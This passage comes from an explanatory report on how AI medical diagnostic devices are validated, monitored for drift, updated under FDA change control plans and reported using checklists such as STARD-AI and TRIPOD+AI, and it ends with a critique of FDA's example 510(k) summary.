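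A local sample can reveal a large shortfall in a device's performance but not a small one. Suppose the manufacturer reports a sensitivity of 92%, and one patient in ten has the disease. The clinic sets its alarm so that a device with a true sensitivity of 92% would trigger it less than 5% of the time.

| Patients sampled | With disease | Misses that trigger the alarm | Chance of alarm if true sensitivity is 85% | If it is 80% | If it is 70% |
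|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 5 or more | 17% | 37% | 76% |
| 500 | 50 | 8 or more | 48% | 81% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 14 or more | 65% | 95% | Over 99% |

With 200 patients, the clinic will probably notice a drop in sensitivity to 70% but will usually miss a drop to 85%. It can measure specificity much more precisely, to within about 4 percentage points, because 180 of the patients are healthy. It will learn almost nothing about subgroups, some of which will contribute only two or three of the 20 diseased patients.

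### Should local tests replace external validation?

Some researchers argue that recurring local validation should replace one-off external validation. A good result at four other hospitals doesn't show how well a device will perform at a fifth, and a result from 2024 may not hold in 2027. A hospital that regularly tests the device on its own patients' data gets current evidence of how well it performs for them.

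UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes a sepsis model that performed poorly at several health systems, reportedly because it relied on prescriptions for intravenous antibiotics, which doctors write only after they suspect infection. Dozens of sepsis models are on the market, and health systems can't compare which predictors those models use.

The main objection to testing again at each new site is that small hospitals lack the cases and staff. A clinic that screens 500 people a year needs two years to find 100 with disease, and it may be buying the device because it has no eye specialist to grade photographs.

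Small clinics could pool their cases. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes targeted monitoring through distributed data networks, which generally let hospitals run the same analysis without sharing their records. But pooling can hide a failure at one clinic. Suppose ten clinics each contribute ten diseased patients, and sensitivity is 92% at nine of them and 50% at the tenth. The pooled sensitivity would average 88%, and the 14-miss rule would trigger an alarm only about a third of the time. The tenth clinic's own ten cases would include three or more misses 95% of the time, compared with 4% at a clinic where sensitivity is 92%.

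Even a small clinic can usefully check a device for gross failure, but that check can't replace the maker's external validation, which has enough patients to detect moderate weaknesses and takes place before any clinic depends on the device. The case for recurring local tests is strong only if they supplement that validation.

### Drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the patients, equipment or clinical routine after validation. It can make a device less accurate even though the software stays the same. The FDA says in its draft guidance that users may not notice the loss of accuracy if the process is highly automated, or if the device predicts an event that other clinicians will deal with later.

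The obvious check is to keep comparing the output with the true diagnosis. But patients whom the retinal device clears may not see a specialist for years, so the clinic has to watch other signals:

| Signal | Possible cause of a change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ungradable photographs | Dirty lens, new staff, older patients | Errors on gradable photographs |
| Brightness, sharpness, camera model and software version | New or faulty equipment | Changes in the patients |
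| Missing values and duplicate records | A fault in the data connection | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Age, sex and reason for the visit | A different population | Changes in how disease looks within each group |
| Distribution of scores and share of referrals | Different prevalence, or a change in the device's accuracy | Errors that cancel out |
| How often clinicians override the advice | Worse advice, or less trust in it | Errors that clinicians also make |
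| Share of referred patients who have disease | Lower specificity or lower prevalence | Missed disease |

None of these signals measures accuracy by itself. At 10% prevalence, 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the device should refer about 182 of 1,000 patients a month, and the number would usually vary by chance between 158 and 206. If a new camera lowers sensitivity to 70%, the clinic misses 22 more diseased patients a month, but referrals fall only to about 160 and would stay within the usual range in more than half of such months. If prevalence instead rises to 15%, referrals rise to 223 and trigger an alarm, although the device works as well as before.

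The clinic can close much of this gap by having a specialist grade a random sample of the patients the device cleared. In a sample of 200, the specialist should find about two patients with disease if sensitivity is 92% and about seven if it is 70%.

The FDA draft describes what a maker's monitoring plan may contain:

- methods for detecting changes in performance and assessing their effect on safety
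- methods for watching the likely causes, including patient demographics, prevalence, input data, data corruption and users' behaviour
- software processes that include monitoring where the device is in use
- a plan for timely updates and corrective action
- procedures for telling users about the results.

Whether the FDA can require a monitoring plan depends on the device's route to market. It can make a plan a condition of premarket approval. When it grants a De Novo request, it can make monitoring a special control for that type of device. For a 510(k), it generally doesn't require a plan unless a special control already does. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, so most makers can choose whether to submit a plan, even though the agency says that testing before sale may not fully control the risks of a changing environment.

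All makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but this is a weak safeguard against drift. If a patient loses sight two years after a "no referral" result, perhaps nobody will connect the loss with the clinic's change of camera.

Recalls provide some evidence of what goes wrong after launch. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today* summarises a study led by Johns Hopkins University, which *JAMA Health Forum* published in August 2025. Publicly traded companies made or sold 53% of the AI devices but accounted for nearly 99% of recalled units. Clinical validation was missing for 40% of recalled devices from private companies, 78% from established public companies and 97% from smaller public ones. (HealthExec words these as shares of a single group, but they add up to more than 100%, so they presumably describe each type of company separately.)

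These figures don't show that missing validation caused the recalls. It would be more informative to compare the share of recalled devices that lacked validation with the share among devices that were never recalled. The unit count also reflects sales, since one recall of a widely used product can involve thousands of units. The figures don't separate drift from faults present at launch.

### Updates planned in advance

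A maker can respond to drift by retraining its model, but a significant change normally needs a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission in advance for specified changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans for AI devices. According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, the plans are optional, and the law allows them for all types of device.

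The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether it will apply at all sites or only some. The modification protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

The maker of the retinal device might plan to retrain the model each year to reduce false alarms. For each new version, it would collect new training and test data, withhold the test data from the developers, and compare the new version with both the original device and the latest released version. To pass, the new version might need significantly higher specificity and a sensitivity no more than 2 percentage points below the original's. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that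 version. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

Comparing each new version with the original model prevents small losses in performance from adding up. If each version were instead allowed to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity from 92% to 82% with every version passing its test.

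The plan must keep the device within its intended use. These examples follow the logic of the FDA guidance:

| Change to the retinal device | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Retraining listed in the plan, with every criterion met | No |
| A new camera that meets the plan's specifications and passes its tests | No |
| The same retraining, tested by a different method from the one in the plan | Very likely |
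| An infrared camera that the plan doesn't mention | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Predicting disease before it appears | Yes |
| A change to the plan itself | Generally yes |

The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates and for versions adapted to individual hospitals. Adapted versions could suit each hospital's patients better, but a result from one hospital would then be weaker evidence of how the device performs at another.

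*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper on devices that change over time, proposes measuring a new version's "retention", its performance on earlier data sets. Low retention may be a concern if the old data still represent some of the intended patients. For example, poor results on photographs from camera A would matter if half the clinics still used that camera, but not if all had replaced it.

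Helsedirektoratet advises repeating all or part of the local validation after each update. A clinic can save work by running the old and new versions on the same 500 stored photographs. If the advice changes for 18 patients, a specialist needs to grade only those 18 to see which version does better. This comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make.

### How a test set wears out

New test data are expensive, so a maker may want to test every version on the same sequestered photographs. But the more versions it tests, the more likely it is that a poor one will pass by chance. A version whose true sensitivity only equals the goal has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the maker tests twenty such versions and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

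Developers also learn about the test photographs from each result, even if they never see them. Suppose they create 200 models that guess at random and test each on the same 400 photographs, half of them showing disease. They reverse the answers of every model that scores below 50%, then combine all 200 by majority vote. The combined model will be right on about 71% of the test photographs, but on only 50% of new ones. Honest developers inflate their test scores in the same way, unintentionally, whenever they build on the versions that scored best, because those versions scored well partly by luck.

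Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a solution called the reusable holdout, in which developers can't see the test data or the exact scores. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the test data. If the two are close, the developers learn only that they are close. If they differ, the developers get the test result with random noise added. The method can answer a huge number of questions, but it can handle only a limited number of cases in which the model has overfitted. That limit depends on the size of the test set.

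In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a team that includes four FDA researchers, write that medical test sets are usually too small for such methods. They let the maker learn only whether each version is approved, but even these answers can influence the next version. The first answer leads to one of two possible second versions, the next to one of four possible third versions, and so on, which makes 1,023 possible tests over ten rounds. Dividing a 2.5% error allowance equally among these tests would leave 0.0024% for each, so even good updates would rarely pass.

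Feng and colleagues therefore pass the allowance from each approved version on to later tests. They also account for the similarity between versions, which often share most of their training data. In their experiments, these procedures controlled the rate of wrong approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods. However, the procedures don't make old photographs represent new patients or cameras, so the maker still has to refresh the test set as practice changes.

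If a maker's change control plan involves using the same test data several times, the FDA asks what measures will prevent bias, but it doesn't forbid the reuse.

### Models built in hospitals

Opinions differ on whether models that hospitals build themselves should follow the same rules as commercial ones. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. UC San Diego, itself an academic centre, recommends a unified approach for all health AI tools, whether a records company, an AI company or researchers built them.

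Gottlieb's distinction makes sense for the first of the three events, because a hospital that builds a model can test it on the patients it will serve. But the hospital's patients and cameras change as they do elsewhere, and its developers can make a test set unreliable through repeated use just as quickly as other developers can. Separate rules would therefore need to cover monitoring and updates, and require new evidence before another hospital adopts the model.

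## Reporting the validation and judging the report

A hospital considering a device built elsewhere rarely sees the validation data. It has to rely on a journal article or a regulator's summary and can't judge what the writers left out. Researchers have therefore drawn up reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper about a given kind of study should contain.

### Which checklist fits which study

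Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list guidelines for medical studies that use machine learning. Six of them are relevant to a diagnostic device:

| Checklist | Published | Kind of study | Example for the retinal device |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy | The pivotal study of the "refer" and "no referral" results |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Developing or evaluating a prediction model | A version that gives each patient's probability of disease |
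| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early clinical use, including safety and human factors | The first weeks in which specialists see the score |
| SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | Protocol for a clinical trial | The plan for randomly assigning patients to screening with or without the device |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Completed clinical trial | The results of that trial |
| CLAIM | 2020, updated 2024 | AI in medical imaging | A paper on how the team built and tested the model |

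STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI overlap. According to the 2021 protocol for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the TRIPOD checklist may be more suitable if a study is mainly about a model that calculates an individual probability. The retinal device calculates a score and then converts it into advice, so its maker should choose between them based on what the device shows users. If users see only the advice, STARD-AI fits better.

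*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) treats CLAIM as the main checklist for most imaging studies that are not trials, and recommends combining checklists when a study has several aims.

Some reporting advice is out of date. In 2023, Chen and colleagues referred readers to the 2015 version of TRIPOD, which Collins and colleagues say researchers should no longer use.

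### The four aspects in STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, adapted an existing checklist for AI. The new version has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four revised. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing software that detects AI-written text, paraphrases them all. Most of the items that bear on the four aspects can be sorted like this:

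| Aspect | New or revised items | Items kept from the older checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Source of the data; who labelled them and how; how developers built the model, with sample sizes; patients' characteristics in each data set | None |
| Validation data | Rules for selecting both patients and data; whether the mix of disease matches the intended population; how an external test set differs from the development data | Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience sample; reference standard; masking |
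| Precision | None | None |
| Accuracy | Analysis of errors, bias and fairness | Table of results against the reference standard; confidence intervals; indeterminate results; missing data |

Other new items cover the intended user, commercial interests and access to data and code. Authors also have to state whether they stored the model's outputs for others to check. With those outputs and the reference diagnoses, an outsider could recalculate the sensitivity.

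The paraphrase uses "precision" to refer to confidence intervals, a third meaning in addition to positive predictive value and the agreement of repeated measurements. Authors must describe their equipment, software versions and image processing well enough for others to repeat the work, but they could satisfy all 40 items without photographing any patient twice.

TRIPOD+AI has 27 items and covers ordinary regression models as well as machine learning. It puts more emphasis than the 2015 version on fairness, sharing data and code, and involving patients in research. Collins and colleagues prefer the word "evaluation" to "validation", which they consider ambiguous, and write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A study can show only how a model performed on certain patients at a certain time.

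TRIPOD+AI's definition of evaluation covers discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness, which all belong to accuracy rather than precision. A model could therefore have an exemplary TRIPOD+AI report even if its risk score for a patient jumps from 20% to 35% when a nurse retakes the photograph.

One defence of both checklists is that a precision study is usually separate and smaller, and the maker may report it elsewhere. If so, the accuracy paper should say where, because readers who rely on the checklists won't notice that the precision study is missing.

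### Complete reports of poor studies

A complete report can describe a poor study. If the retinal team splits its photographs at random by image and says so, it has reported its method properly, but leakage inflates the result. Reviewers judge the methods with a different kind of tool, which rates the risk of bias.

For prediction models, that tool is now PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) developed from a 2019 version. One part deals with how researchers developed a model and the other with how they evaluated it. Each part covers participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. There are 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. If the answer to an evaluation question is "no" or "probably no", reviewers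 rate that area as having a high risk of bias. They also rate applicability, or how well the study's patients, predictors and outcome fit the reviewers' question.

The usual tool for judging diagnostic accuracy studies is QUADAS-2. It covers patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. Verification bias, for example, falls under flow and timing, because some patients never get the reference standard.

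Reviewers can't judge methods that a paper doesn't report. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older PROBAST. One reason was that many studies did not report their tuning, calibration or safeguards against leakage, so a full rating with the AI version would mainly have measured underreporting rather than demonstrated bias. An "unclear" rating therefore doesn't show whether a study is biased.

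### Do checklists improve reports?

McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) write in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* that guidelines can make reports more complete, especially where authors know them well. But six years after the first version of TRIPOD, *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* concluded that reports of such models in cancer research needed to improve. Collins and colleagues cite more than a dozen publications on prediction studies that left out key details.

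This doesn't prove that checklists fail, because many authors may not have used them. An improvement over the years wouldn't prove that they work either, since reporting might have improved anyway. A journal could test whether checklists work by enforcing one for a random half of its submissions and having reviewers score all the published papers without knowing which half each came from. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system that would suit this trial. For now, a completed checklist mainly helps readers find information and is weak evidence that the study was sound.

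### What the regulator publishes

The FDA publishes a summary on its website for most devices it authorises. In a 510(k), the maker writes the summary and must include enough detail to explain why the device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. The maker may instead file a 510(k) statement, a promise to supply information to anyone who asks. For a De Novo device, the FDA publishes a decision summary, which it intends as an "objective and balanced" account of the evidence.

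In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends that the public summary of an AI device include the following:

- a statement that the device uses AI, and how
- the type of model and its limitations
- the size, source and patient characteristics of the development and validation data, and how the maker kept the two independent
- the statistical uncertainty of the results
- how the maker will update the model, if it plans to.

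Makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The draft also suggests an optional model card, a short description of the device under standard headings, which makers may adapt.

| Part of the card | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Device information | Name, version, date, model architecture |
| Regulatory status (only for cards used outside the public summary) | Authorisation status, file number |
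| Description | Intended users, patients and setting; instructions; inputs and outputs; benefits; degree of automation |
| Performance and limitations | Accuracy with 95% confidence intervals; precision (reproducibility); known biases and failures; poorly represented groups; details of the test data |
| Risk management | Possible harms; local acceptance testing; monitoring; updates |
| Development | Source, type, size and quality of the data; reference standard |

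The card covers all four aspects, including the precision results that STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI omit.

The FDA cites research in which model cards increased users' trust and understanding, and adds that appropriate information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. But more trust is an improvement only if the device is trustworthy. A better experiment would test whether clinicians can use model cards to tell good devices from poor ones.

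### How much the public record leaves out

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined the public documents for all 903 devices on the FDA's list on 31 August 2024.

| Content of the public documents | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 55.9% of 903 |
| A statement that there was no such study | 218 | 24.1% of 903 |
| Neither | 180 | 19.9% of 903 |
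| Design of the study | 246 | 48.7% of 505 |
| Sensitivity | 183 | 36.2% of 505 |
| Specificity | 176 | 34.9% of 505 |
| AUC | 82 | 16.2% of 505 |
| Information on sex subgroups | 145 | 28.7% of 505 |
| Information on age subgroups | 117 | 23.2% of 505 |

Of the 246 studies with a stated design, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. Readers could find sensitivity results from a clinical study for only about one in five of all the devices.

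In the survey, makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study (13 of 505) and 7.8% of those with a statement that there was none (17 of 218). Hardware, rather than the lack of a clinical study, may explain much of this difference. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's accuracy.

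Other surveys found similar gaps. *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis* (Othman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 130 FDA-approved devices. At the time of submission, 126 had been evaluated only retrospectively, and 93 had no publicly reported assessment at more than one site. Lunde's more recent search also found few registered prospective trials. Nobody can make the same count for Europe, which has no public list of CE-marked AI devices.

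All these surveys measure only what makers disclose publicly, and makers send regulators more than that. If a summary has no results for women, the maker may have reported them in its confidential file, or may never have calculated them. Some devices, such as software that only sharpens a scan, may not need a study of diagnostic accuracy. A survey of public documents can't distinguish these cases, but a hospital choosing a device can ask the maker for the missing results before it signs a contract.

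### A procedure for reading a validation report

The reader should begin with the intended use statement and then look for answers to these questions:

| Aspect | Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How do the patients compare with those the device is for? | "Representative", without figures |
| | Did diseased and healthy cases come from the same clinics and equipment? | Different sources, or no breakdown |
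| Validation data | Did any test site also supply training data? | The maker split one database at random |
| | How did the maker select the patients? | It chose clear images or obvious cases |
| | Who established the correct answers, and what could they see? | One grader, or graders who knew the device's output |
| | When did the maker lock the model and its cut-off? | After seeing the results |
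| Precision | What did the maker repeat, and what changed between repeats? | It ran the same file again, or did no study and gave no reason |
| | How often did results change for patients near the cut-off? | Only an overall agreement rate |
| Accuracy | Does the confidence limit beat a goal set in advance? | Only the estimate does, or there was no goal |
| | How many patients got no result, and what if they count as errors? | No count |
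| | How common was the disease in the study and in the clinic? | Predictive values from an enriched set |
| | How many diseased patients were in each subgroup? | Percentages without numbers |

If a clinician makes the final decision, the reader should also look for a reader study. Leakage and a cut-off chosen after seeing the results are more serious problems than a missing subgroup analysis, because they undermine the accuracy figures altogether. Without a subgroup analysis, the overall figures still hold, but it is unclear whether they apply to everyone.

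The FDA's draft contains a complete example of a 510(k) summary for hypothetical software that screens electrocardiograms (ECGs) for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall. Makers are likely to copy the example, so its gaps could reappear in summaries for real devices.

The training data came from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks. The summary gives their age, sex and race but not the models of ECG machine, so a reader can't check whether one machine recorded most of the diseased patients. It describes the patients as representative of the disease population without giving figures for that population. The percentages for race and sex are identical in the training and validation data, which in a real summary would suggest that someone copied them.

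The validation data came from 25,000 patients in five health systems. The summary describes the training and validation data as independent, but it labels the training hospitals A and B and the test sites A to E. If A and B are the same hospitals in both lists, 41% of the test cases came from sites that supplied training data. All the patients had had a heart ultrasound, presumably because a doctor had ordered one, so they may have had more disease than the people the software is meant to screen.

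The example has no precision results, although reproducibility is one of the FDA's own model card fields. Repeating an ECG is harmless, so the draft's exception for devices that may hurt patients doesn't apply.

Sensitivity was 84% (82.9% to 85%) against a goal of 75%, and the positive predictive value was 55.3% (54.1% to 56.4%) against a goal of 50%. These results come from a group in which 20% of the patients had the disease. If only 10% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 35%, well below the 50% goal.

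The software returns an error message when an ECG fails its quality check, yet every patient in the results table has a positive or negative result. The maker excluded ECGs with corrupt or missing leads, which is reported in the model card but not in the main text. By contrast, Carter and colleagues reported how many ECGs their software rejected and how the results changed when they counted those as errors.

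The worst fault is the summary's claim that the new device performs better than the predicate, with a sensitivity of 87% compared with 82%. The 87% comes from the development data. On the validation data, the new device's sensitivity was 84%, which is within the predicate's confidence interval of 78% to 85%.

A real file from 2025, the De Novo summary for ArteraAI Prostate, reports precision much better. It specifies what changed between repeats and gives results for every sample. But it gives inconsistent numbers of scans, and all three laboratories used the same model of scanner. A hospital should ask the maker which number is right and whether it has tested the software with the hospital's model of scanner.
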